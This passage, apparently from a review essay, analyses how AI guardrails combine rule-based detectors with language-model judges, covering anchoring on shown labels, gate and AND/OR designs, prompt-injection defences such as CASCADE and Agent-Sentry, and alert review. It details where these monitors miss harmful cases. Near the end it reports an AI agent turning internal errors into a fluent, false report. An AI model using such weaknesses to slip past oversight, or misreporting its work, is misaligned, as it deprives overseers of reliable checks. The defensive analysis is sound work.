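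Every function in a given run carried the same label, so the labels could not have improved sensitivity by adding information. Shahriar and colleagues argue that if the models had simply treated a label as a reason to look harder, false positives should not have risen, because a closer look at harmless code would find nothing. The models' explanations support this argument. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only after reading that a senior security engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in two more and named the wrong problem in five.

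That is good evidence that a cue can change a verdict without improving the analysis behind it. But showing a real detector's output wouldn't necessarily make the whole system worse. Under the contingent-criterion model, a judge that becomes more suspicious after every alarm can benefit when alarms are more common in harmful cases.

Suppose a tool marks 60% of vulnerable functions and 20% of harmless ones as VULNERABLE and the rest as SAFE. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to each label as it did in the experiment, and its errors were unrelated to the tool's, its false negatives would fall from 26.9% to 22.0% and its false positives from 63.5% to 57.7%. Its d′ would rise from 0.27 to about 0.58, although it would be reading the code no better. The tool alone would still separate the functions better than Claude would with the labels. If the tool instead marked half of each group as VULNERABLE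 at random, Claude's d′ would fall slightly, from 0.27 to 0.23.

The wording of an assurance mattered more than the wording of an alarm. Shahriar and colleagues also tested a softer cue, which said that the code had passed or not passed its security checks before merging. In five of the models, an explicit SAFE moved the detection rate by an average of 11.1 points from its neutral level, while "passed" moved it by 4.1. The explicit alarm and "not passed" each moved it by 8.0 points. A guardrail that has to report a clean result would therefore do better to name the check that passed than to print SAFE, but softening an alarm may not reduce its effect on the judge.

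Some judges become less likely to agree with a label when they see it. When GPT-5.2 was told that an analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE, its detection rate fell from 90.1% to 81.1% and its false positive rate from 86.0% to 77.7%. Mistral Small 3 also shifted away from the explicit labels, but it shifted towards the softer ones. With such a judge, a list of fired rules could increase false negatives, so a designer can't assume that an alarm will make the system more cautious.

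The labels had more influence on difficult cases. For flaws that a reader can find only by following values through the code, the explicit labels changed detection by 19.7 points on average, compared with 12.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Temkit (2026), as summarised in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), similarly found across 12 models that the tone of earlier turns in a conversation shifted later judgements most when the model was uncertain about the item. Some guardrails use rules to decide the clear cases and send only the ambiguous ones to a judge, and a shown score would have the most influence on those ambiguous cases.

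*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* varied the recorded outcomes and the facts of past cases shown to a judge. The two had opposite effects on the new decision. Showing a guardrail's judge similar past alerts and the reviewers' decisions on them could therefore appear to make no difference, because the two effects cancel out.

Other sentences in the prompt can outweigh the label. When Shahriar and colleagues told the models that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms, detection fell an average of 25.4 points below its neutral level. Describing the damage from a missed vulnerability changed detection by 0.2 points. If a team adds the rules that fired to a prompt and, in the same revision, asks the judge to avoid needless blocks, it won't know which change affected the error rates.

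### Extra material and structured hints

Kumar and colleagues tested longer additions. Their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the errors it found in answers that an assistant had written from retrieved passages. Without the passages, it made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer and found 60.7% of the real errors. With passages that belonged to a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints and found 76.1% of the errors, because some of the extra complaints happened to match real errors. With the correct passages, it made 7.5 false complaints and found 92.3%.

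The wrong passages served the same purpose as a list of fired rules from another case. The result is consistent with a judge that is more likely to flag a case when it is given more text. A guardrail could make this mistake by carrying old warnings into a new, unrelated task.

A list of possible faults had a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a taxonomy of 25 kinds of requirement for checking whether responses followed detailed instructions. The judge found 7.7 percentage points more of the violations, but its false alarm rate rose by 19 points. A prompt that lists every guardrail rule, including those that did not fire, resembles such a taxonomy. But Liu and Gao's checklist led deepseek-chat to call more code safe, so a designer can't predict from either study which error a full list of rules would increase.

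Telling the judge what an acceptable answer must satisfy was more useful. It removed 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer, averaged over the combinations of inputs, though it didn't help the judge find more errors. In a separate test, the judge assessed whether a response met every requirement in its instructions instead of whether it was good. It then wrongly reported 40.5% of the satisfied requirements as violated, down from 55.3%. For the pump invoice, giving the judge a line of company policy that permits same-day payment when the contract requires it might prevent more false positives than any change to how the fired rules appear.

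Requiring citations also helped. When the researchers numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found fell by only half a point. This was a single run on 33 error-free answers, with about 95 false complaints instead of 111, and it missed the researchers' target of a 25% reduction. But a citation adds little work, and it lets a reviewer see whether an "unsafe" verdict rests on the contract or only on a rule that fired.

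Whether a comparison helps a judge depends on how many acceptable answers there are. Adding a reference summary to a news article raised false positives on correct sentences from 31% to 70%, because a good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out. On questions with one correct answer, adding the reference to the source material raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points. A rule that compares an invoice's bank account with the supplier's record is like those questions, since only one account is right. A rule that flags amounts above 10,000 euros is more like the summary case, because it compares a payment with what is usual, and many legitimate payments are unusual.

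Bare scores, which don't identify what to fix, also did poorly as feedback to the model that had written the text. This matters for designs in which the protected agent reads the guardrail's output. In one test with 300 responses, giving the model a score from 1 to 5 and having it revise raised the share of satisfied requirements by 3.6 points. Simply asking for a revision raised it by 5.9 points, and giving an accurate list of the failed requirements raised it by 7.4.

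False positives rose most steeply in the test that most resembled showing a judge a structured detector's output. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another. The checker links each claim in an answer to the source sentences that support or contradict it, and reports a fault when the links form certain patterns. On its own, the checker found 92.7% of the errors in 390 answers, with 5.6 false complaints per error-free answer. The language model, reading the source directly, found 91.5%, with 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer.

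The researchers then wrote the links out as text and gave them to the language-model judge in place of the plain source. On a smaller set of 166 answers, the judge found 97.9% of the errors, but its false positives rose from 3.36 to 18.39 per error-free answer. It could not weigh the evidence as the checker's fixed patterns did. When a program outside the prompt applied those patterns to the same evidence, it produced far fewer false positives. This was one run with one judge, which no longer had the source's original wording. A list of three fired rules is also far shorter than the links and probabilities this judge had to read.

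## Systems that use the score outside the judge's prompt

A guardrail can leave its rules to ordinary code, as Kumar and colleagues' checker did with its patterns. The judge gives an opinion on the case without seeing the structural score, and the code combines the two. The formula in that code determines which of the rules' mistakes the judge is able to correct:

| How the code combines them | Harmful cases the rules miss | Harmless cases the rules flag |
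|---|---|---|
| Gate: the judge can only escalate, and only when confident | The judge can catch them | They stay flagged |
| OR: flag if either one flags | The judge can catch them | They stay flagged |
| AND: flag only if both flag | They stay missed | The judge can clear them |
| Average of the two scores | A high enough judge score catches them | A low enough judge score clears them |
| Rules decide, the judge advises | They stay missed unless a person acts on the advice | They stay flagged unless a person acts on the advice |

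Each formula also has a drawback. Gates and OR add some of the judge's false alarms, AND drops harmful cases that the rules catch but the judge accepts, and an average can make either error.

Hiding the score doesn't stop the rules and the judge from making the same mistakes. Readers often can't tell whether a judge sees the rules' score, because papers tend to describe the formula in detail and the prompt hardly at all. Chennabasappa and colleagues' account of LlamaFirewall is one of the clearer ones, because it lists what the judge reads, which doesn't include the small classifier's score.

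### A judge that can only escalate

AgentTrust is the best-documented gate. In Yang's test on 630 actions of the kind the rules cover, the gate raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The rules alone missed about 21 of 344 dangerous actions (6.1%), while the rules and judge together missed 3 (0.9%). Each setup flagged 4 of the 188 harmless actions (2.1%).

Judging alone, Sonnet missed 7.8% of the dangerous actions, more than the rules did. The combination worked because the two mostly failed on different actions. Of the 21 dangerous actions that got past the rules, three also got past Sonnet, close to the one or two expected from its 7.8% miss rate. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with two checkers whose errors are nearly independent.

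The confidence threshold matters more with some judges than with others. On its own, GPT-5.5 flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions, and Yang had to set a stricter threshold for it than for the Claude models. With that threshold, the combination still reached 97.5% accuracy. Yang set the thresholds by hand, so a team that changes its judge would have to find a new one. The 98.3% is the best result among four judges, but the worst was only 0.8 points lower, so reporting the best exaggerates the benefit very little.

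The rules did much worse on the held-out set, where the extra rule pack raised accuracy to only 56%. The set has 189 actions, which a second person labelled independently. About half are cases that depend on intent.

| System | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
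| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The gated combination reached only about 78% on this set. The rules had flagged more than a fifth of the harmless actions, and the judge could not clear them because it could only escalate. Yang therefore recommends the gate for traffic that resembles what the rules cover, and a judge that can overrule the rules for everything else. This is sensible, but it requires labelled examples of recent traffic, because a designer can't otherwise tell that the rules have stopped working.

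AgentTrust's results are probably evidence about hidden scores, because its judge doesn't appear to see which rules fired. Yang writes that the judge reads the action in context and returns a verdict, a reason and a confidence, but doesn't print the prompt. All the judges used the same prompt, and Yang reports results for them without the rules, which suggests that the prompt leaves out the rule output. But Yang also calls the rules an "advisory signal" when the judge leads, and doesn't explain whether the judge or the code receives that signal.

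AgentTrust does show its judge past decisions on similar actions, and Yang compared this with using those precedents outside the prompt. On 98 actions whose danger depends on intent, code that copied the verdict of the most similar past action was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. Harmful commands look almost the same as their harmless counterparts, so the code kept finding the wrong one. The judge was right 70% of the time without precedents and 79% with correctly labeled ones. When the precedents were the judges' own earlier verdicts, it was right 72% of the time, or 84% if the system kept only verdicts on which two judges had agreed.

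The filtered verdicts unexpectedly beat the correct labels, though with 98 cases the gap of about five could be chance. Still, Kumar and colleagues found the reverse. A fixed formula did better with their structured evidence because it suited the task, whereas "copy the nearest case" is a bad formula for intent. A structural score built from the amount and a few urgent words may be closer to that bad formula than to the one that suited its task.

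### Requiring one flag or two

The downside of letting either checker flag a case depends heavily on how rare harm is. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated bank transfers, about 0.12% of which were part of money laundering. Its detector averaged two boosted-tree models, which combine many small decision trees learned from labelled data, rather than using hand-written rules. The language models received the surrounding transfers as text but never saw the detector's score.

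The evaluation set keeps all 1,251 illicit transfers from the test data but only 2,502 of the roughly one million legitimate ones. Nitarach and colleagues published how often the detector and each language model were right on the same transfers, so the results of combining the two with AND or OR can be calculated. The table gives these results for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model tested.

| Arrangement | Illicit transfers caught, of 1,251 | Legitimate transfers flagged, of 2,502 |
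|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 711 | 127 |
| Qwen3.5-397B alone | 1,232 | 2,375 |
| OR | 1,233 | 2,394 |
| AND | 710 | 108 |

The OR rule catches 522 more illicit transfers than the detector by flagging nearly everything, which would produce about 980,000 false alarms in the full test data. The AND rule removes 19 of the detector's 127 false alarms and loses one detection, but this is weak evidence of the model's judgment because the model agreed with almost every alarm it was shown.

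AND did worse with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, removing 23 false alarms but losing 59 detections. In that run the model gave no answer for about a tenth of the transfers, and the scoring counted a missing answer as "legitimate". A guardrail that requires both checkers to agree has the same weakness if it treats a timeout as approval, because it drops any alarm from the rules when the judge fails to respond. With OR, the system would fall back on the rules.

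These language models did barely better than flagging everything, partly because the prompts never identified which transfer to assess, and 324 of the 3,753 prompts didn't even contain it. A competent judge with a proper prompt would produce better results. But when only one transfer in 800 is illicit, even a judge that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate transfers would add about 10,000 false alarms to an OR combination.

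Nitarach and colleagues also used the detector's score to choose which cases the language model decided. If a score fell in a chosen band below the alarm threshold, the model's answer replaced the detector's. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and prompt, this raised recall (the share of illicit transfers caught) from 56.8% to 58.5%, but lowered precision (the share of alarms that were correct) from 84.8% to 73.8%. This amounts to roughly 21 more illicit transfers caught and 130 more false alarms. The tradeoff was better on a second dataset, where recall rose from 18.8% to 25.8% and precision fell from 60.2% to 50.8%.

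The researchers picked the bands using the same answers they then scored, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works. On the first dataset, they didn't try some narrow bands just below the alarm threshold, and one of those might have done better. The underlying problem is that many of the illicit transfers the detector missed scored around 0.1, much like ordinary transfers, so the score can't be used to pick them out for the judge. The method would miss the fraudulent 9,500-euro invoice for the same reason.

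In one of the paper's control experiments, a deliberately unrealistic router used the correct labels to help choose which cases went to the language model. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 68.1% to as much as 87.3%, but the gain came from the choice of cases, not from the judge. Replacing the judge with a line of code that always answered "illicit" also gave 87.3%. Anyone testing a gated guardrail would do well to run the same control, by replacing the judge with a constant "unsafe" and checking whether the results get worse.

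### Averaging a weak score with a strong one

Averaging can let the rules move a correct judge's score in the wrong direction, as in the payment example. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging on RAGTruth, a public collection of model-written answers in which people marked claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The rules search the source for the values in an answer, allow for small differences in spelling or format, and check some of the arithmetic. Two language models scored the same 2,700 answers separately, and code averaged each model's score with the rules' score. The paper doesn't print the judge's prompt, but it describes the judge as running independently, so the rules' score was almost certainly hidden from it.

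They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Signal | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.640 | 0.416 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 0.846 | 0.681 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged | 0.841 | 0.692 |
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.843 | 0.694 |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini, averaged | 0.837 | 0.705 |

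With both judges, averaging made the overall ranking slightly worse but slightly improved average precision, which gives more weight to the answers ranked as most suspicious. The rules may therefore have helped to identify the worst answers while adding noise further down the list. However, the differences are about a hundredth or less, and the paper gives no margins of error, so both are weak evidence.

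Răduță and colleagues reasonably conclude that a plain average is the wrong formula and suggest a learned weight. But a learned weight would have added little. If both scores followed normal distributions and their errors were unrelated, the best possible weighting would raise the AUROC from 0.846 to about 0.86. Any overlap in their errors would change that figure, and moderate overlap would lower it.

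They also suggest an OR combination, which would flag an answer when either signal passes its own threshold. Those thresholds would need care. At the threshold the researchers chose, the rules caught 84.2% of the faulty answers, but their precision of 41.5% means that they also flagged about 64% of the sound ones. An OR combination would also flag all of those sound answers. The rules were most useful where they had definite values to look up, with an AUROC of 0.667 on texts written from structured records and about 0.57 on summaries and answers to questions. For a payment guardrail, that favours a rule that compares account numbers over one that counts urgent words.

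AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and doesn't give the error rate at any one of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging would have produced more false positives or more false negatives in a working guardrail.

### When a referral counts as a detection

Error rates can also change even when the system's behaviour does not. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own guardrail, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The protocol is a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and CASCADE checks the text that passes between them. It can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. It combines rules with a score for how closely the text resembles known examples, and it can also send some referred cases to Llama 3, a language model running on the same machine.

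On 5,000 texts, a set of rules alone caught 61.05% of the harmful ones and flagged 6.05% of the harmless ones. The pipeline caught 94.77% and flagged 11.70%, and adding Llama 3 changed neither figure. The results are rather different when counted by what happened to each text.

| Arrangement | Harmful: blocked | Harmful: referred | Harmless: blocked | Harmless: referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 2,124 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
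| Pipeline without Llama 3 | 28 | 3,269 | 23 | 155 |
| Pipeline with Llama 3 | 1,471 | 1,826 | 72 | 106 |

The 94.77% counts a referral as a detection. The pipeline without Llama 3 blocked only 51 texts and sent 3,424, or 68.5% of all traffic, to a person. If only blocks count, it caught 0.80% of the harmful texts and wrongly stopped 1.51% of the harmless ones. Both ways of counting are valid, but the first measures a system in which a person reviews the referrals, and few companies could afford to have somebody read two thirds of their traffic.

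Llama 3 changed 1,492 referrals to blocks, and 1,443 of those texts were harmful. This cut the share of traffic needing human review from 68.5% to 38.6%, but it also blocked 49 harmless texts that a person might have released. These changes don't affect the figures under the first convention, which counts a text as flagged whether the system refers it or blocks it. Only changing a referral to "allow" could have affected them, and CASCADE's policy code rejected all 93 such changes from Llama 3.

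Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated what would have happened if the policy code had accepted the 90 suggestions in which the model judged the text harmless. Accepting them would have removed 57 false positives and added 33 false negatives, lowering the false-positive rate from 11.7% to 8.0% and raising the false-negative rate from 5.2% to 6.2%. The lack of any classification gain therefore came from the policy code and does not show that the model had nothing to contribute.

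The jump from 61.05% to 94.77% is also a poor measure of what the later stages add, because the pipeline uses a different set of rules from the one tested alone. The pipeline's rules flagged 83.53% of the harmful texts and 52.66% of the harmless ones. The later stages cleared 750 of the 801 harmless texts these rules had flagged, but wrongly flagged 127 others. This is weaker evidence for letting a second stage overrule the rules than it appears, because a detector could do well on these test texts by recognising how they are wrapped. About two thirds of them consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and each wrapper appears only with harmful texts or only with harmless ones. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline caught 85.84% of the harmful texts and flagged 21.13% of the harmless ones.

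The audit also found that all 23 of the harmless texts that the pipeline blocked without Llama 3 were blocked by a check meant for the system's outputs, which the software was running on the first 100 characters of the input. One was a question about how to reset a forgotten password. Developers rarely publish such faults in their own systems, and it is rather admirable that these developers did. Similar faults may well affect the figures for guardrails that nobody has audited.

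The description of the review stage explains which texts go to Llama 3 and what its answer can change, but not what its prompt contains, so it is unclear whether the prompt includes the rules' output. Even if it does, the policy code already limits the effect this could have.

### Giving the rules the last word

CASCADE ended up with a judge that could add blocks but never clear anything. Wahi recommends designing systems in a similar way, with deterministic checks in control and the judge only advising, because mechanical checks ignore the tidy names and comments that can sway a judge. For example, if a rule finds that a supplier is on a sanctions list, the system should refuse to pay regardless of any explanation in the invoice.

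The argument for giving rules the last word is much weaker when the rules only measure suspicion. The judge then can't release the money even after reading the pump contract. In AgentTrust's harder test, following the rules would have flagged 22.4% of the harmless actions. Letting the rules overrule the judge protects against wrong approvals of things a rule covers, but it doesn't help with the fraudulent invoice, which no rule covers, unless the judge's advice reaches a person who can stop the payment.

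A designer can give different rules different kinds of authority. The sanctions rule could block outright, while the rule on large sums could send the case to a judge with power to release it. Testing on past cases could show which treatment suits each rule. A single structural score makes this harder, because a total of 0.7 could come from one broken prohibition or from two mild suspicions.

### Giving the judge the origin of the data

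A designer who hides the score can still give the judge facts that the rules rely on. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal, et al., 2026) uses provenance, a record of where each value in a tool call came from. A bank account number, for example, might come from the user's message, the company's address book, or a stranger's email.

Agent-Sentry first classifies each proposed action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous, based on the order of the tool calls and where their values came from. The researchers tried both hand-written rules and a boosted-tree model for this step. Ambiguous actions go to a second check, which allows them if the sensitive values are on an approved list and come from a trusted source. Only the remaining actions go to a judge, which compares each one with the user's request and reads a short, clearly marked excerpt of any relevant outside content.

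On two public benchmarks, the whole system blocked 94.3% of the injected instructions that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of the legitimate runs. These figures don't isolate the judge's contribution. The judge also never receives the inputs that the first classifier confidently misclassifies.

Sequeira and Iqbal describe the judge's inputs as the request, the action and the excerpt, and don't mention the classifier's label. The label is therefore probably hidden from the judge, though their summary may leave out parts of the prompt. The inputs they describe are more useful to the judge than a label would be, because it can compare the excerpt with what the user asked for.

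A provenance line would show the judge that the fraudulent invoice's account number came from an attachment and not from the supplier's record, even though the invoice triggers no rule. This could reduce false negatives without a rule about account numbers. It could also reduce false positives on the pump invoice, where the account number matches the record and only the amount looks unusual.

The weak point of Agent-Sentry's record is that the agent itself reports where each value came from, and an agent that has just obeyed a malicious email may get it wrong. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge this and don't fully trust the reports on their own. Ordinary code can check part of the record, for example by searching the user's message for the account number that supposedly came from it.

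## Pipelines in which the judge reviews alerts

Security teams often have a tool that produces more alerts than they can read, and some now use a judge to sort them. The rules run first, and the judge decides whether each alert is correct, so the errors follow the same pattern as in an AND combination.

In these pipelines the designer can't hide that a rule fired, because the judge must be told what it is reviewing. A question such as "Is the warning about line 25 correct?" reveals the alarm even if it omits the magnitude. Without the alarm, the judge would be doing a different task, reading the case with no sign that a rule had selected it. Experiments on alert review therefore have no condition in which the judge isn't told about the alarm. They can show which details help a judge that has been told, but not whether it would do better otherwise.

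### The ceiling on recall

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The rules catch 61% of the fraud and flag 6% of the genuine payments, which is about what Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured for one set of rules on their own. A judge then reviews the alerts, keeps 95% of the true ones and clears 64% of the false ones:

recall: 0.61 × 0.95 ≈ 58%

false positives: 0.06 × 0.36 ≈ 2.2%

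The judge reads 655 payments, of which 61 are fraudulent. It keeps 58 of the fraudulent ones and reduces the false alarms from 594 to 214, so about 21% of the remaining alerts are correct, up from 9%. This is a large improvement for the people who handle the alerts, but 42 fraudulent payments still go through. The judge never saw 39 of them, which would include the fraudulent 9,500-euro invoice, so even a perfect judge would raise recall only from 58% to 61%.

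The designer can raise the maximum share of fraud the pipeline can catch by making the rules more sensitive and relying on the judge to remove the extra false alarms. If looser rules caught 90% of the fraud and flagged 30% of the genuine payments, then after review by the same judge the pipeline would catch about 86% of the fraud and flag about 10.8% of the genuine payments. The judge would have to read 3,060 payments instead of 655, and it might not handle the new alerts as well as the old ones.

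Studies of alert review usually start from a list of alerts, so their error rates leave out the problems the detector missed. A judge that keeps every true alert has no false negatives by this count, even if the detector found only half of the problems.

### Adding context to an alert

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models review alerts from CodeQL, a program that looks for paths by which untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. In one example, a Java program puts a visitor's input into a list between two fixed strings. It deletes the first item, then uses the second remaining item in a database query. CodeQL reports a possible injection attack because it doesn't track which item the program took. A reader who follows the list can see that the item used in the query is a fixed string.

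ZeroFalse gives the judge the alert's rule and message, the relevant code, and a trace of each step between the input and the dangerous operation. It also adds 10 to 20 short guidelines for the type of weakness flagged, covering risky patterns, harmless ones, and operations that people often mistake for protection.

The researchers used 1,974 alerts from the OWASP Java benchmark, of which 525 were false, and 58 alerts from seven real open-source projects, of which 35 were false. They treated false alarms as the positive class, so recall is the share of false alarms that the judge clears, and precision drops when it dismisses a real flaw. On the real projects, GPT-5 had a recall of 0.914 and a precision of 1.0. The table below gives counts calculated from the published figures for five of the ten models. Its last row shows how a program that dismissed every alert would score.

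| Reviewer | False alarms cleared, of 35 | Real flaws dismissed, of 23 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 | 0.955 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 | 0.923 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 | 0.904 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17 | 0 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 | 0.372 |
| Dismisses every alert | 35 | 23 | 0.753 |

F1, the study's main measure, is a poor guide for security work. It ranks the line of code above DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dismissed no real flaws. It also puts gpt-oss-20b close to Grok 4, although gpt-oss-20b would have let through five of the 23 real flaws.

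GPT-5's result is impressive, but the sample is small. A judge that dismissed 12% of real flaws would still have about a one in twenty chance of dismissing none in a sample of 23. Two of the projects also supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real flaws, so the test contains few cases in which a judge had to tell true alerts from false ones within the same project. On the larger OWASP set, Grok 4 cleared about 85% of the false alarms and dismissed roughly 10 of the 1,449 real flaws. But Iranmanesh and colleagues warn that such benchmarks contain hints, for example in comments and variable names, that ordinary code lacks.

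They also compared the full prompt with a simpler one that left out the trace, the guidelines and a checklist. On the real projects, the full prompt raised F1 for nine of the ten models, by an average of 0.18 across all ten. On OWASP, it raised F1 for seven, and the average gain was 0.04. This difference fits the data-processing argument. The OWASP programs are short enough for the simpler prompt to include the whole file, so the trace only repeats what the judge can already read. On the real projects, the simpler prompt showed five lines on either side of each step, so the full prompt gave the judge code it would otherwise have lacked.

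Both prompts included the alert, since even the simpler one contained the rule's identifier and message. The comparison therefore can't show whether knowing about the alert helped the judge, and it doesn't separate the effect of the trace from that of the guidelines. It does suggest that a guardrail should send its judge the documents behind an alert along with the rule's name.

### Who may dismiss an alert

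Dismissing an alert takes more evidence than confirming it, because a reviewer can confirm a flaw by finding one way to trigger it but has to rule out every way before dismissing the alert. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's explanation, however plausible, can't rule them all out. A wrong dismissal is in effect a false assurance, and nobody is likely to look at the case again.

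Their main example is a real flaw in an Android audio driver. The code checks that a number is no greater than 16, then uses it to limit how many values it writes into a 16-slot array. But the number can be negative, and the program later shortens it from 64 bits to 32. An attacker can send −(2³² − 17), which passes the check and then becomes 17, so the program writes past the end of the array. The check makes the write look safe, and both human reviewers and an earlier system based on language models had overlooked the flaw.

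In the EVIDENT system, the language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions needed to run the suspicious code. The model doesn't decide whether the alert is correct. An analyser called Eva then works out every value the variables in the harness could take. EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if Eva proves that the reported error can't occur in the harness, and keeps it if the analysis is inconclusive or fails.

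The model can still cause a false negative by writing a bad harness. If the harness assumed that the audio driver's input lies between 0 and 16, Eva would correctly find no error, because the program it analyzed would leave out the attack. EVIDENT therefore makes the model allow the full range of each relevant number. It also checks that the harness hasn't narrowed that range, that Eva reaches the suspicious operation, and that the harness doesn't skip part of the path in the original alert.

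Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 real alerts about Android kernel drivers: 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two systems that let the model decide. One was BugLens, which they had built earlier to filter such alerts, and the other was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the whole source code. All results below use GPT-5.5.

| Who makes the final decision | False alarms cleared, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 |
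|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, with instructions to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, after reading EVIDENT's harness and Eva's results | 98 | 4 |
| Eva, in the full EVIDENT system | 102 | 0 |

BugLens has the highest overall accuracy, 76.5% compared with EVIDENT's 71.0%, because false alarms are four times as common as bugs in this set. A team that chose BugLens for its accuracy would miss 14 more bugs than with EVIDENT and clear 25 more false alarms.

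The fourth row is the most relevant to a guardrail that shows a tool's output to its judge. GPT-5.5 mostly followed Eva, but where it disagreed, it dismissed four real bugs. In three cases it was wrong about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it discounted Eva's alarm because it judged the operation itself safe. It also cleared four fewer false alarms than Eva did, so giving it the final decision brought no benefit. The difference of four bugs could be due to chance (two-sided exact test, p = 0.125), but the errors are the kind to expect if the researchers' argument is right.

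Reading Eva's results may still have helped GPT-5.5. It dismissed 4 of the 40 bugs with them, while Codex, using the same model without them, dismissed 11 even when told to be careful. The difference is partly because GPT-5.5 was more cautious with Eva's results, as it also cleared 25 fewer false alarms. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the two error rates, was about 1.6 with Eva's results and 1.3 for the careful version of Codex. This is only weak evidence that the results helped the model tell bugs from false alarms, because there were so few bugs and the systems differed in other ways.

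EVIDENT's results also call for some caution. Three other models also dismissed no bugs, but they cleared only 78 to 98 false alarms. All four models reviewed the same 40 bugs, and a system that dismissed 7% of bugs would have about a one in twenty chance of dismissing none of the 40. Li and colleagues also developed their harness checks on these 200 alerts, using harnesses from a fifth model, so the checks may work better on these alerts than on new ones.

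Most guardrail rules can't do what Eva does, because a rule that adds 0.4 for a large sum can't prove that a payment is honest or fraudulent. If a guardrail required proof, a person would have to resolve the false alarm on the pump payment. A designer could still divide the work the same way for narrow facts, with the judge finding the account numbers in the invoice and the supplier's record, and ordinary code comparing them.

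### Sweeps of unflagged cases

A judge can find what the rules missed only by reading cases that triggered none of them. DefenseClaw, Cisco's guardrail for AI agents, sends such cases to its judge by default when it checks prompts and tool calls. According to Cisco AI Defense, the standard mode blocks a case immediately if a rule of high or critical severity fires. It sends doubtful matches to the judge, and a setting called "judge_sweep" also sends everything that produced no signal. If the judge fails while reviewing a doubtful match, the system raises a medium-level alert, so a timeout doesn't count as approval.

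DefenseClaw would therefore give the judge a chance to catch the fraudulent 9,500-euro invoice, but the judge could clear the pump payment only if the company rated large sums below high severity.

Sweeps also create false positives, because unflagged cases are overwhelmingly harmless. In the example with 10,000 payments, the rules leave 9,345 unflagged, of which 39 are fraudulent. If the judge catches half of those 39 and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine unflagged payments, recall rises from 58% to 77%, but false positives rise from 2.2% to 4.0%. The judge also has to read all 10,000 payments instead of 655, which removes most of the savings from running the rules first. Cisco AI Defense's *Policies* calls the judge an optional second opinion for cases where the rules have no clear answer, but with the sweep on, most of what it reads is likely to be ordinary traffic that no rule flagged.

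By default, DefenseClaw checks the agent's written answers with rules alone, and it also uses only rules to check text while the agent is still producing it. The sweep doesn't increase the maximum possible recall in either case.

Another mode runs the judge and the rules at the same time. The judge therefore presumably doesn't see the rules' output, and the software adds any severe rule findings to the verdict afterwards. DefenseClaw thus offers both alert review and something close to a hidden-score design. Cisco says that the standard mode has a lower false-positive rate when the judge is available, and that the simultaneous mode has the lowest rate of missed harmful intent. It gives no figures for either claim, so the documentation is evidence only of the product's design.

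The documentation doesn't include the prompt that the judge receives when it reviews a doubtful match. A sample configuration contains instructions for the judge to look for security problems in a message and name the most serious category. The visible part of this template contains no rule findings, but the template is abbreviated and may not be the one used for reviews. Cisco AI Defense's *Suppressions* states that the review is done category by category, which suggests that the prompt at least identifies the kind of alert being checked. It doesn't specify whether the prompt also includes the matched text or the rule's severity.

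The same page describes a step that removes chosen text before the judge reads a case. This can keep passwords away from an outside provider, or remove harmless system labels that might look like personal data. But it could also remove the text that triggered the alert, so the judge couldn't check whether the alert was right. A team that uses this step would benefit from testing whether the judge still has enough information to review each kind of alert.

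### Checking the judge's quotations

A judge that reviews alerts can also invent evidence. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for a working AI agent system that catches cases where the system hits an internal error and turns it into a fluent but false report. In one earlier incident, the agent read some error pages and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

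Five rules scan each report for signs of past failures, such as error codes in the text, weak sources described with great certainty, or a filler sentence repeated several times. If a rule fires, a judge reads the report and has to quote the passages that support its verdict. Ordinary code then discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the report. If none are left, the software changes the verdict to "clean".

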